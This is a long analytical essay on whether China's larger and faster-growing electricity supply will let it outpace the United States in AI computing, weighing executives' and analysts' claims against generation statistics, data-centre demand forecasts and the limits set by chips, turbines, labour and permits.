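# Will China's electric power buildout outpace the US and decide AI infrastructure?

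## The claim that electricity will decide who leads in AI

China generated about 10,600 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States, according to *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026). It also builds new power plants much faster. Since 2024, several American technology executives and analysts have argued that this difference could settle which country leads in artificial intelligence. They argue that the data centres that train and run AI models use as much electricity as cities, and that American companies have trouble getting it while China has plenty. The boldest of them expect China to end up far ahead of everyone else in AI computing power. Sceptics answer that the US can find enough electricity at a price its AI companies will pay, but China lacks good chips.

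### Power, energy and chips

An AI data centre holds thousands of specialised processors, sometimes hundreds of thousands. They are used for training, which produces a model by running huge quantities of data through it, and for inference, which is customers' everyday use of the finished model. Both turn electricity into heat, which the building must use more electricity to remove. One Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a yardstick, draws 700 watts by itself and about 1,400 watts with its share of cooling, networking and storage, according to Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. At that rate, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts. Operators try to run such expensive equipment around the clock and as near to full capacity as they can, as the Washington think tank CSIS explained in *The AI Power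 Surge*. A single new site can demand a gigawatt.

A gigawatt (GW) measures the rate at which electricity is supplied or used. One gigawatt is one billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy equal to one billion kilowatt-hours. A steady gigawatt over the 8,760 hours of a year comes to 8.76 TWh. The US generates about 4,417 TWh a year (China's total divided by 2.4), equivalent to a steady 504 GW.

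Power plants rarely produce electricity at a steady rate. Their nameplate capacity is the most they can produce at one moment under ideal conditions, and their capacity factor is the share of that maximum they deliver over a year. A nuclear reactor runs near its maximum most of the time. A solar farm produces nothing after dark, so a gigawatt of solar panels yields perhaps a fifth or a quarter of a gigawatt on average. The gigawatts a country adds each year measure nameplate capacity, so comparing countries by them overstates the relative gains of the country that builds more solar and wind.

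Electricity alone computes nothing, of course. What a country can actually use depends on two inputs:

> usable computing = the smaller of (power available ÷ power needed per unit of computing) and (number of chips × computing per chip)

A country's AI computing capacity is limited by whichever is scarcer, chips or the power to run them. For example, a country with 1 GW available for AI could run about 714,000 H100s at 1,400 watts each. If it owned only 500,000, more power would not increase its computing capacity. If it owned a million, about 286,000 would sit idle, and buying more H100s would not help, although more efficient chips would because they need less power per unit of computing. The power also has to be available at the site when the chips arrive, which national totals do not measure.

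Electricity can put China ahead of the United States in AI only if power is what limits American AI and China has enough chips to use its own power. Advocates of the claim have argued mostly for the first condition.

### The advocates and their figures

The computing used in the largest training runs had been growing about threefold a year. Aschenbrenner extrapolated that trend to estimate how large a single training cluster, a group of chips working on one model, would become. He rounded the power need to one kilowatt per H100 chip.

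| Year | Chips (in H100 equivalents) | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts |
| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 GW |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 GW |
| 2030 | 100 million | over $1 trillion | 100 GW |

The last of these would use 876 TWh a year, more than 20% of US electricity production. He projected that electricity use by all AI worldwide, including inference, would rise from the equivalent of 1–2% of US production in 2024 to 100% by about 2030. He used US production only for scale, since part of the demand would be in other countries.

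Power, he thought, was "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply. There was little spare capacity, long-term contracts had tied up most of it, and a new nuclear plant takes a decade. A buyer might wait a year for chips but much longer for power, land and permits. Yet his own projection would strain chip supply at least as much. By 2028 AI would need about 20% of US electricity, but it would also need as many leading-edge wafers as TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was producing in total when he wrote. By 2030 it would need four times TSMC's capacity. His ranking of power above chips therefore depends on his judgement that chip supply can grow faster, and it assumes that buyers are free to order the chips they need. US export controls limit what Chinese companies may order.

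Aschenbrenner thought Americans could end the power shortage with natural gas if they chose to. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania alone produced enough to generate almost 150 GW continuously, or 250 GW in more efficient plants. Supplying the 100 GW cluster would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and the power plants would cost around $100 billion. He called the barriers of climate commitments, permitting and utility regulation "entirely self-made", and he feared that American companies would build in the Middle East instead. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach later checked the essay's date-specific forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

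Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, brought the argument to a House committee on 9 April 2025. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, Schmidt (2025) described discussions of data centres of 1 to 5 GW, "even up to 10", and warned that future computing might need 100 times more energy. He also wrote that China was investing heavily in AI and in its grid at the same time. In person, he repeated the 10 GW figure and added a forecast that is not in the written testimony. He said the most likely estimate was that data centres would need 29 GW more by 2027 "and 67 more gigawatts by 2030".

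Just before that came a stranger line. "Many people" thought, he told the members, that the industry's share of total generation would go from 3% to 99%. The wording is the same in the official record, the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), and in the separate transcript by Iyer (2025), in *US Lawmakers Probe AI's Role in Energy and Climate*. It does not survive contact with his own forecast. Together 29 and 67 make 96 GW, which, running without pause, would use 841 TWh a year, or about 19% of what the US now generates. (If he meant 67 GW as the whole increase by 2030, the share is 13%.)

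If data centres used 99% of all electricity and everyone else's consumption stayed the same, they would need about 48,000 GW, which is absurd. If Schmidt meant demand equal to 99% of today's generation, the figure would be about 500 GW, five times his estimate. He named no source. He may have had in mind a projection like Aschenbrenner's, or he may have misspoken. David Turk, a former deputy energy secretary who testified beside him, cited Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimates that data centres used 4.4% of US electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. Schmidt told one member that he did not understand the grid side of the industry as well as the member did, and told another that he was "not enough of an expert" to answer a question about the backlog in gas turbines.

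Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (July 2025) makes the most careful case that electricity will decide who leads in AI. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that American AI would need at least 50 GW of capacity by 2028. It expected a single frontier training run to require a 2 GW data centre in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. With a handful of companies competing, training would need 20 to 25 GW, and Anthropic cited expectations that inference would need at least as much. According to the report, a gigawatt-scale data centre takes up to two years to build, so one opening in 2028 needs its permits by 2026. Connecting a new power plant to the grid typically takes four to six years, and a new transmission line takes more than ten.

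Anthropic also cited the Berkeley forecast in gigawatts, as 74 to 132 GW for all American data centres in 2028. This matches Turk's percentages only if data centres' power draw averages about half their capacity over the year. Sites that run only AI may well use a larger share. But at half capacity, Schmidt's 96 GW would be a little under 10% of current generation, so 19% is better read as an upper limit.

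Anthropic contrasted the United States with China, which added over 400 GW of generating capacity in 2024, about ten times the American figure, and where construction permits typically take three to six months. But it expressly rejected the view that the United States cannot build enough. It asked the federal government to open federal land, speed up environmental reviews and help with transmission lines, all under existing law.

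OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025) introduced the term "Electron Gap" in September for the difference between Chinese and US power growth. On 27 October, Lehane (2025), the company's chief global affairs officer, made the same argument in a submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and OpenAI's accompanying public post, *Seizing the AI opportunity*, called electrons "the new oil." Lehane wrote that China had added 429 GW of power capacity in 2024, more than a third of the entire US grid, while the US had added 51 GW. He proposed a national target of 100 GW a year, nearly double the US figure.

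China's 429 GW and the American 51 GW are both additions of nameplate capacity. The 12% that Lehane set beside the American figure is its ratio to China's, whereas the September paper used 12% for the US share of global electricity growth. Lehane wanted a tax credit for chip factories extended to transformers, AI servers and AI data centres. He also asked for grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers, a strategic reserve of raw materials, and faster permits. In return, he offered data centres that cut their consumption when the grid is under strain.

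Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, made the strongest prediction when he told the Financial Times on 5 November 2025 that "China is going to win the AI race", as reported in Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). He complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations while Beijing subsidised energy to encourage companies to run Chinese chips. By that evening he had issued a statement placing China "nanoseconds behind America", and a week earlier he had called the US "well ahead". His subsidy argument concerns the price of electricity, not its quantity. Cheap power makes an inefficient chip less costly to run, but it does not increase the supply of chips. In December he spoke about quantity again, saying that China had "twice the amount of energy we have as a nation", as quoted in Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom* (2026).

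Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds its own data centres, made the claim most fully. At Davos in January 2026 he called electrical power the limiting factor for AI deployment. He said chip production was growing exponentially and electricity supply by a few per cent a year, so "very soon, maybe even later this year", companies would be making more chips than they could turn on. He made an exception for China, which he said was installing over 1,000 GW of solar a year, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He divided that figure by four or five to allow for night and weather, and arrived at about 250 GW of steady power, or half of average US electricity use.

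Musk was right to make the division, but he applied it to the wrong number. China's energy regulator counted 543 GW of new capacity from all sources in 2025, Energy Connects reported. Even if all of it had been solar, Musk's method would give 110 to 135 GW, about a quarter of American use. He also said China was building 100 GW of nuclear power. A few months earlier, OpenAI had counted 33 reactors under construction there, about a third of that capacity at roughly a gigawatt each. On a podcast the same month, Musk said he expected Chinese generation to approach three times the American level in 2026, according to Liang and Chen of the trade publication DIGITIMES. He has also predicted that China will "far exceed the rest of the world" in computing power, as Yew and Wen note.

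### Builders as witnesses

People who build data centres know whether they can get power when they want it, so their views on this deserve attention, especially when they have backed them with spending. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* recounts how xAI, facing a long wait for grid power in Memphis, rented mobile gas generators that cost far more per unit of electricity than a large power plant. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* quotes Mark Zuckerberg of Meta as saying that his company would probably build bigger clusters "if we could get the energy to do it", then proposes a way around the problem. But xAI still got its data centre running. Such experience is good evidence of delay and extra cost, but much weaker evidence of how much electricity the country could supply to buyers willing to pay. AI companies may be willing to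 pay a lot, since SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the industry closely, puts the revenue from an AI cloud at $10–12 billion a year per gigawatt.

The speakers also have interests at stake. Huang sells chips, has valued the Chinese market at $50 billion, and objected to state regulation in the same remarks. *Is China about to win the AI race* (Nolan, 2025) raised the possibility of a vested interest at the time. Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for faster permits, and OpenAI was also asking for public money. Schmidt asked Congress to make fusion a national priority and mentioned that he invests in it. Musk told his Davos audience that Tesla and SpaceX were each working towards 100 GW a year of solar production, and that space would be the cheapest place for AI within three years. The speakers may still be right, and they disagree on enough to rule out coordination. But their interests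 help explain why complaints about American permits so often cite Chinese statistics.

The people who make this claim have little experience of China. David Fishman, a Shanghai-based energy consultant quoted by Energy Connects, calls grid connection "a non-issue in China" for new data centres. If electricity does not hold China back, then the supply of chips limits Chinese computing, and building more power plants would not increase it. Musk makes an exception for China, which he expects to be able to turn on all its chips, but that could be true even if China has very few.

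## What national electricity figures and forecasts show

Official statistics from both countries confirm that China has a large lead over the US in electricity. But its lead in growth is smaller than the figures for new power plants suggest.

### Generation, capacity and growth

China generated 10,575 TWh of electricity in 2025, 4.8% more than in 2024, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué* (2026). The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted 4,429 TWh from large American plants, which gives the ratio usually quoted, 2.4. Adding the EIA's estimate of 93 TWh from small solar installations, such as rooftop panels, lowers the ratio to 2.3. The ratio for consumption is also 2.3, with 10,573 TWh in China and 4,536 TWh in the US, according to the energy think tank Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026).

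Ten years earlier China used 5,802 TWh. Its annual consumption has since grown by about 4,770 TWh, which is more than the US now uses in total. US consumption grew by only 0.6% a year from 2015 to 2024, so utilities had little recent experience with expansion when growth jumped to about 3% in both 2024 and 2025. China also has far more people to supply, and the average American still uses 75% more electricity than the average person in China.

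China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025. That figure is sometimes given for 2024, for which the usual count is the 429 GW that OpenAI cited. The National Bureau of Statistics of China put total capacity at 3,891 GW at the end of 2025, up 16.1% from a year earlier. That implies a total of about 3,352 GW at the end of 2024 and an increase of about 540 GW during 2025, close enough to confirm that the 543 GW figure belongs to 2025.

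Solar and wind made up 47.3% of China's generating capacity at the end of 2025 but only 22% of the year's output, according to Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026). The table below estimates how much electricity the new plants would produce if they ran at the same capacity factors as existing ones. The solar and wind additions come from pv magazine's *China adds 315 GW of solar in 2025* (2026), and the other additions are calculated from the statistics bureau's totals and growth rates. Each capacity factor is the source's 2025 output divided by its average capacity during the year.

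| Source | Added in 2025 (GW) | Capacity factor | Average output of the additions (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 315 | 13% | 40 |
| Wind | 119 | 22% | 26 |
| Thermal, mostly coal | 91 | 48% | 44 |
| Hydro | 13 | 38% | 5 |
| Nuclear | 2 | 90% | 1 |
| All sources | 540 | | about 117 |

China's record year therefore added the equivalent of about 117 GW of steady output. Dividing capacity by four or five, as Musk did, is about right for the whole mix of new plants, but the divisor for Chinese solar alone is nearly eight. The 91 GW of thermal plants would generate more electricity than the 315 GW of solar. They could generate even more, since Chinese coal plants run at about half their capacity, partly for lack of customers.

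Growth in electricity consumption is a second measure, and Ember reports it for both countries in one series. In 2025, consumption rose by 503 TWh in China, an average of 57 GW, and by 131 TWh in the US, an average of 15 GW. China's growth was 3.8 times the American figure, down from 4.8 times in 2024 (631 against 132 TWh). OpenAI's figures for nameplate capacity added in 2024, 429 GW in China and 51 GW in the US, differ by a factor of 8.4. Consumption figures measure what customers bought, not what plants could have produced, but they are much more relevant to supplying a data centre than nameplate solar capacity is.

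Anyone repeating the calculation should use growth rates from a single series. Chinese electricity consumption rose 3.7% in the first ten months of 2026, while generation in the statistics bureau's monthly series, which covers only larger industrial companies, rose 1.8%.

### What uses the new electricity

Solar and wind supplied 94% of China's electricity growth in 2025, according to Ember. Solar output rose by 336 TWh and wind by 138 TWh. With nuclear output also up, coal generation fell by 71 TWh. In the US, solar and wind met 74% of a much smaller increase. US coal generation rose by 85 TWh, largely because gas had become expensive and power companies switched to coal.

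Industry (manufacturing, mining and construction) used 6,637 TWh in 2025, or 64% of China's electricity, according to China Information News (2026), but services and households together accounted for half of that year's growth. Growth rates in the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026) imply that total use rose by about 320 TWh in January to October 2026 from a year earlier, and that about 220 TWh of the increase came from industry. Vehicle charging accounted for 54 TWh, about twice the 26 TWh from internet data services. Household use fell slightly because the autumn was cooler than in 2025, when a heatwave sharply increased demand for air conditioning.

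AI therefore still uses a small share of China's electricity. A large increase in national generation does not by itself leave electricity for data centres, since factories and cars may already have used it. The relevant measure is how much China could generate beyond what its other customers want.

### How much China has to spare

The 117 GW of average output from new plants was about twice the 57 GW of new demand, so older plants ran less. In the first ten months of 2026, the average Chinese plant ran for the equivalent of 2,406 hours at full power, 214 fewer than a year earlier, according to official data reported in Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026). Part of the fall comes from the growing share of solar, which runs for relatively few hours, and the rest comes from surplus capacity.

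Goldman Sachs analysts expect China to have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, triple what they expect all the world's data centres to need, according to *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025). They also found that eight of the 13 American regional grids were already at or below critical levels of spare capacity. A grid's reserve margin is its capacity beyond peak demand, as a percentage of that demand. David Fishman, the consultant who calls grid connection a non-issue in China, told Roytburg (2025), in *AI experts return from China stunned*, that China's reserve margin has never fallen below 80 to 100%, against about 15% on American grids.

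Roytburg does not explain how Fishman counts solar and wind, but Fishman must be including much or all of their nameplate capacity, even though solar produces nothing on a winter evening. Without solar and wind, China had about 2,050 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, which would be 80% more than peak demand only if the peak were about 1,140 GW. The peak cannot have been that low, because demand averaged 1,207 GW over the year. American planners usually credit solar and wind only with what they can be relied on to deliver when demand is highest, so Fishman's two percentages are not comparable.

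China still has a surplus when only thermal, hydro and nuclear plants are counted. If its peak demand is a quarter above average, or about 1,510 GW, those plants would give it a margin of 36%, more than double the American 15%. After setting aside a 15% reserve, China would have about 315 GW left. This is a rough estimate that treats all hydro as available at the peak, but it makes Goldman's 400 GW for 2030 believable.

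The future surplus depends on how much capacity China builds, and forecasts of that differ widely. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to add 1,500 GW, two-thirds of it renewable, Yew and Wen report. The research firm BloombergNEF projects more than 3,400 GW over five years in its base case, according to Forgash and Pike in *China ramps up energy boom flagged by Musk*. Neither article explains the gap. The official target may be a minimum, whereas BloombergNEF calls its projection an Economic Transition Scenario, which suggests it is based on what would be profitable to build. The two may also count capacity differently.

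Growth so far favours the plan's lower figure. BloombergNEF's projection requires an average of 680 GW a year, a quarter more than the record set in 2025, while the plan requires 300 GW. In the first ten months of 2026, Chinese capacity grew by about 270 GW, of which solar contributed only about 130 GW. The 2025 record probably included projects that would otherwise have been finished later, because developers rushed to complete them in the first half of that year, before less certain prices for solar and wind power took effect in June.

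Even 1,500 GW of new capacity would meet the demand growth that Chinese officials expect. If the renewable part performs like the solar and wind added in 2025 and the rest performs like existing thermal plants, it would deliver about 395 GW on average. The National Energy Administration expects annual consumption to grow by around 600 TWh each year to 2030, according to National Business Daily's *国家能源局：“十五五”时期预计全国年均用电增量将达6000亿度左右* (2026). After five years, annual consumption would be 3,000 TWh higher, which equals an average of about 340 GW. On these figures, China's present surplus would grow slightly.

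BloombergNEF is surprisingly optimistic about the US too. Its figure for China is almost six times its figure for the US, which implies nearly 600 GW of new American capacity in five years. That is almost 120 GW a year, more than the 100 GW a year that OpenAI proposed as a national target. The figure refers to nameplate capacity, and American developers may not build it.

### Forecasts of data-centre demand

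China's computing centres used 170 TWh in 2025, about 1.6% of national consumption. Newspapers repeated this figure in November 2026, but the National Energy Administration first gave it in May, according to Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026). Goldman estimates that American data centres already use about 6% of a smaller national total, which would be about 270 TWh. Forecasts for the next few years vary widely. Where a forecaster gave only a share of national electricity, the table applies that share to 2025 consumption, so those amounts are low estimates.

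| Forecast | Share of electricity | TWh a year | Steady GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| China 2030, National Energy Administration | 6% | 800 | 91 |
| China 2030, Beijing Institute of Technology | 4.8% | 526 | 60 |
| China 2030, BloombergNEF | 2% | about 210 | 24 |
| US 2028, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory | 6.7–12% | 325–580 | 37–66 |
| US 2030, BloombergNEF | almost 7% | about 315 | 36 |
| World 2030, International Energy Agency (IEA) | under 3% | about 950 | 108 |

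For China, the official forecast is the most plausible of these, at least on current trends. Reaching 800 TWh requires growth of 36% a year, and consumption at the country's eight national computing hubs has been growing by about 40%. BloombergNEF's forecast of 2% is so close to the present share that China may pass it within a year or two. The Beijing Institute of Technology's forecast, reported in China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026), implies a national total of only about 10,950 TWh in 2030, which China should pass in 2027. Its share is therefore too high for the amount of electricity it predicts.

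Ember cites an IEA forecast that the world's data centres will use about 950 TWh of electricity in 2030, up from about 500 TWh in 2025. The Chinese government expects China's data centres alone to use 800 TWh in 2030. The two forecasts cannot both be right, because that would leave about 150 TWh for the rest of the world, much less than American data centres use today.

Nobody knows exactly how much electricity data centres use now. The Energy Institute, an industry body, estimated 788 TWh worldwide for 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source*. That is more than 1.5 times the IEA's figure for the same year. Definitions also differ within China. Electricity use in the internet data services category was 89 TWh over ten months of 2026, a much lower monthly rate than the 170 TWh counted for all computing centres in 2025.

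The forecasts also use different methods. The Berkeley researchers estimate demand from the number of servers in use and the power each one draws, so their range depends on how many chips companies will buy and how hard they will run them. Aschenbrenner extended a trend in the size of training runs. Utilities often start from the connection requests they receive. A developer who wants one data centre may apply to several utilities and build wherever power is available first, so adding up the requests can count the same project several times. Some of the projects will never find a customer. Requests are also based on the most power a site might draw, which can be well above its average.

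Forecasters expect modest near-term growth in total US electricity generation and consumption. EIA's *Solar power generation drives electricity generation growth over the next two years* (2026) projected that generation would grow by 1.1% in 2026 and 2.6% in 2027. In July, IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* forecast that consumption would rise by close to 2% in 2026. These forecasts may prove too low, and slow growth could be a sign that data centres are waiting for power. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's estimate that American AI will need 50 GW by 2028, because the EIA's two years of projected growth come to about 19 GW for all customers.

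The range of forecasts hardly matters for China's national supply. Even under the official forecast, computing centres would need only 72 GW more than they used in 2025, which is about a fifth of the growth officials expect in total consumption and far less than Goldman's estimate of spare capacity. Ember cites projections that data centres will account for around half of US demand growth to 2030, so a forecasting error there could determine whether a regional grid has enough power.

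### From the national total to the site

A data centre cannot use surplus power a thousand kilometres away unless transmission lines connect the two. Jia (2026) explains in *算力用电年均新增一千亿度以上，怎么接住？* that China's computing centres cluster in the east, where renewable power is scarce, while the best wind and sun are in the west, where demand for computing is lower. The government is building long-distance lines and encouraging companies to put data centres near western wind and solar farms.

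Northern Hebei, in the province around Beijing, is a test of Fishman's view that connection is a non-issue. Data centres already use more than 10% of the electricity there. Wang Zesen, of the regional grid company's research institute, told Yicai Global that local governments can start construction fairly quickly, but that connecting a project to a high-voltage substation takes "at least three to five years" even in the fastest case. During peak demand one evening in August 2026, 11 computing centres in the area cut their consumption by more than 100 megawatts to help the grid. They were asked to use less because China's hundreds of gigawatts of spare power were elsewhere.

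## Whether the United States can power its data centres

American data centres also need power at particular sites, and the US has much less capacity to spare than China. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (December 2025) makes the most detailed case that the data centres will get this power anyway. It concludes that shortages would probably delay American construction by months rather than years.

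### Epoch AI's estimate of supply

Epoch AI expected American AI to need between 30 and 80 GW by 2030, but assumed 100 GW to test a harder case, about four times California's average use. Meeting that demand would require US electricity supply to grow by 2 to 3% a year. The US has not sustained that rate since the 1980s, although it has reached it in the last two years.

Epoch AI argues that American electricity supply stayed flat while China's climbed because Americans did not want more power. People who think America cannot build often cite the same contrast as evidence. Epoch reasons that prices would have risen if builders had failed to keep up with demand, yet after inflation American electricity prices have barely changed in 20 years. This is a good argument about the past, although Epoch overstates it by calling supply flat for four decades. CSIS dates the stagnation from about 2007,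 and notes that annual consumption grew by some 800 TWh between 1982 and 1991. That earlier growth supports Epoch's case, because it shows that the country expanded supply quickly when customers wanted more power.

Epoch AI first considers gas as a source of new supply. GE Vernova plans to make 20 GW of turbines a year by 2026 and 24 GW by 2028. Siemens plans 22 GW a year, rising to over 30 GW by 2028. Together they would make roughly 245 GW from 2026 to 2030, but they sell to the whole world. The US provides about 40% of GE Vernova's revenue and 20% of Siemens's. If American customers took the same shares of turbine capacity, they would get about 70 GW. Grid planners count on only about 80% of gas capacity at peak demand, which leaves 57 GW, and AI would get only part of that. Rich American buyers could outbid others for a larger share, and Mitsubishi Heavy, the other large manufacturer,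 would add to the total.

The US installed 40 GW of solar in 2024, and five more years at that rate would add 200 GW. Epoch AI divides this by five to get 40 GW of useful supply for data centres. That is about right as an average over a year but too high for the hours when the grid is under most strain. According to CSIS, PJM, the largest American grid operator, credits solar with 13% of its nameplate capacity at those times. By that measure, 200 GW of solar would count as 26 GW, though batteries would raise the figure.

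Demand response requires no new power plants. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings, and much of it sits idle the rest of the time. A Duke University study, which Epoch AI relies on, estimated that the grid could take on 76 GW of new data centres if they cut their annual use by 0.25% at times of peak demand. That is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours a year. The study spreads the cuts over about 85 hours, so a data centre would give up about a quarter of its load, on average, in each of those hours. A 1% cut would make room for 126 GW.

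| Source of power to 2030 | Epoch AI's figure (GW) | Stricter estimate (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens | over 200 worldwide | 57 |
| Solar | 200, reduced to 40 | 26 |
| Demand response | 76 | 76, if data centres agree to it |

On the stricter estimate, gas and solar provide 83 GW at peak demand, which is less than the 100 GW target even if AI gets all of it. AI won't get all of it, because other customers' demand is growing too and utilities must replace retiring plants before they can serve anyone new. Epoch's conclusion therefore depends heavily on demand response, or on kinds of generator that its turbine count leaves out.

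Epoch AI admits several of these weaknesses. It does not know what share of turbine orders is for AI, and it worries that nobody can predict how demand response would work at close to 100 GW. Google has agreed to cut consumption in Indiana and Tennessee when the grid is strained, but data-centre companies objected when PJM proposed a scheme that would have become compulsory if too few volunteered. Epoch doubts estimates that put demand at around 250 GW, but if they proved right, the sources in the table would fall far short.

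### What AI companies can afford to pay

Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, gives more weight to the generators missing from that count. His firm had earlier warned about the state of the grid, but by March 2026 he was arguing that the US could add enough power if buyers accepted less efficient equipment. Only three companies make the large combined-cycle turbines, which use their own exhaust heat to generate more electricity. But SemiAnalysis tracks 16 makers of gas-fired equipment, Patel said in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. Their products include turbines based on jet engines, piston engines like those in trucks, and fuel cells. Nebius, a cloud company, runs ship engines to power a Microsoft data centre in New Jersey. Patel expects each type to supply tens of gigawatts, and all of them together hundreds. He thinks about half of new data-centre capacity will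 use behind-the-meter power, generated on the site, by the end of the decade.

Such power usually costs more than grid power, but electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. In Patel's example, an H100 costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and doubling the price of power would raise that by about 7%, to $1.50. At 1,400 watts for each H100, the ten-cent increase implies a starting price of around seven cents per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for a large American customer. Epoch AI finds that chips in the most advanced data centres cost about ten times as much as power. At that ratio, tripling the power price would raise the combined cost of chips and power by less than a fifth.

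Waiting for cheap grid power costs far more than paying extra for electricity. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, a data centre drawing one gigawatt all year uses about $610 million of electricity, and paying twice the price would double that. On SemiAnalysis's estimate of AI cloud revenue, a company that waited six months for grid power would give up $5–6 billion in sales per gigawatt. This is why it made commercial sense for xAI to rent expensive generators in Memphis.

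Comparing data-centre plans directly with turbine production understates the generating capacity needed, because Patel counts only IT power. Cooling and conversion losses add 20 to 30%, and the system also needs about 20% in reserve because generators sometimes break down or need maintenance. If turbines can run at 90% of their rating, as he assumes, a gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.7 GW of generating capacity.

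### The case that electricity is the tightest constraint

In early 2025, CSIS argued in a paper partly funded by OpenAI that electricity was the binding constraint on American AI. Developers cared most about how soon they could get power, and in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, they could wait up to seven years. CSIS wrote that the largest cloud companies could not get enough electricity for the chips they already had.

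The US had 1,318 GW of generating capacity, 172 GW more than in 2010, but solar and wind had replaced coal plants and are less dependable at peak demand. The grid operator PJM credits coal with 84% of its capacity at peak, onshore wind with 34%, and solar with even less. By that measure, CSIS found that national capacity had stagnated and might even have fallen. It concluded that the country had effectively no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data-centre demand needed a matching gigawatt of dependable supply in the same region.

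Epoch and Patel say that the grid has plenty of spare capacity. They disagree with CSIS mostly because CSIS looks at peak demand, when there is little to spare, while they look at the rest of the year. A data centre that requires grid power in every hour needs new plants, but one that can reduce its load or run its own generators during the worst 85 hours may need far fewer. Whether power is scarce therefore depends partly on the terms that data centre operators will accept.

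CSIS is more convincing on timing. It reported that a project ordering a large turbine at the time was unlikely to open before 2030. Smaller turbines take 18 to 24 months from order to operation, compared with 36 to 48 for combined-cycle turbines, according to Epoch AI. American companies have built faster before, adding over 220 GW of gas capacity between 2001 and 2005. But the claim about idle chips now looks outdated. By March 2026, Patel was calling chips the biggest bottleneck and saying their owners wanted to use each one as soon as it was made.

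### The construction record

Epoch AI has found that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre doubles about every ten months. Few industries short of power could sustain that growth. However, the largest sites may not be typical, because they get the best locations and the most attention.

SemiAnalysis tracks the whole data-centre market. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) counts 33.8 GW due to open in 2027 in the 20 leading states, roughly three-quarters of it already under construction. It forecasts another 62.2 GW nationwide in 2028, most of it not yet started. The two-year total of 96 GW is close to the 100 GW by 2030 that Epoch used as a demanding test. If this forecast is even roughly right, the US will need the extra power about two years earlier than Epoch assumed. The firm's forecasts have grown quickly. The SemiAnalysis data that CSIS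 used in early 2025 showed just over 80 GW that could open by 2030.

The 2028 figure is uncertain because builders have not yet shown they can work at that speed. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Oracle took only about a year to find several gigawatt-scale sites for Stargate, their data-centre programme with SoftBank. The first, in Abilene, Texas, combines on-site gas with solar and batteries elsewhere on the Texas grid. But sections of the site were still under construction in late August 2026, according to a photograph in *Texas hits brakes on data centers — and Elon Musk's plans* (Bickerton, 2026).

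About 5,000 people worked on Abilene's 1.2 GW data centre. At the same ratio, 62 GW would need almost 260,000 workers, and the US has about 800,000 electricians in total. Patel is relaxed about generators but calls labour a "humongous constraint". He expects builders to ease the constraint by importing large, ready-wired sections of data centres from factories in Asia, some of them in China.

Shortages already delay data centre projects. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, found that a lack of skilled workers and equipment threatened even projects backed by large technology companies. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reports that Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh expects 50 to 60% of projects to miss the one-to-two-year schedules that developers are counting on. Neither Martucci nor Arshad says how much of the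 delay comes from power, and a project may be late only because it lacks skilled workers such as plumbers.

Data centres use a small share of US grid capacity, so comparing their growth rate with the grid's overstates the current strain. Since 2000, power to data centres has grown by an average of 19% a year while grid capacity has grown by 2%, according to an analysis by the insurance broker Howden that Arshad cites. But data centres took only about 5% of capacity in 2025, so 19% growth would use about 1% of the grid, half of what a 2% expansion adds. If both rates continue, data centres would take almost 11% of capacity by 2030, and their growth alone would then use up everything the grid added.

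### Federal help and state resistance

The federal government has mostly tried to speed up construction. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to issue permits faster for large data centres and the power equipment that serves them. His administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, called for keeping existing power plants open and expanding the grid. That October the energy secretary asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to write rules for connecting very large users to transmission lines. These measures can shorten some waits, but CSIS points out that states hold most of the authority over retail electricity rates and utilities' new plants. States also issue many environmental permits.

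Epoch's estimate did not account for the possibility that states might stop issuing permits. Patel thought permits would be manageable in a country with 50 states. He recommended Texas as a place to avoid red tape, but five months later the state began restricting permits.

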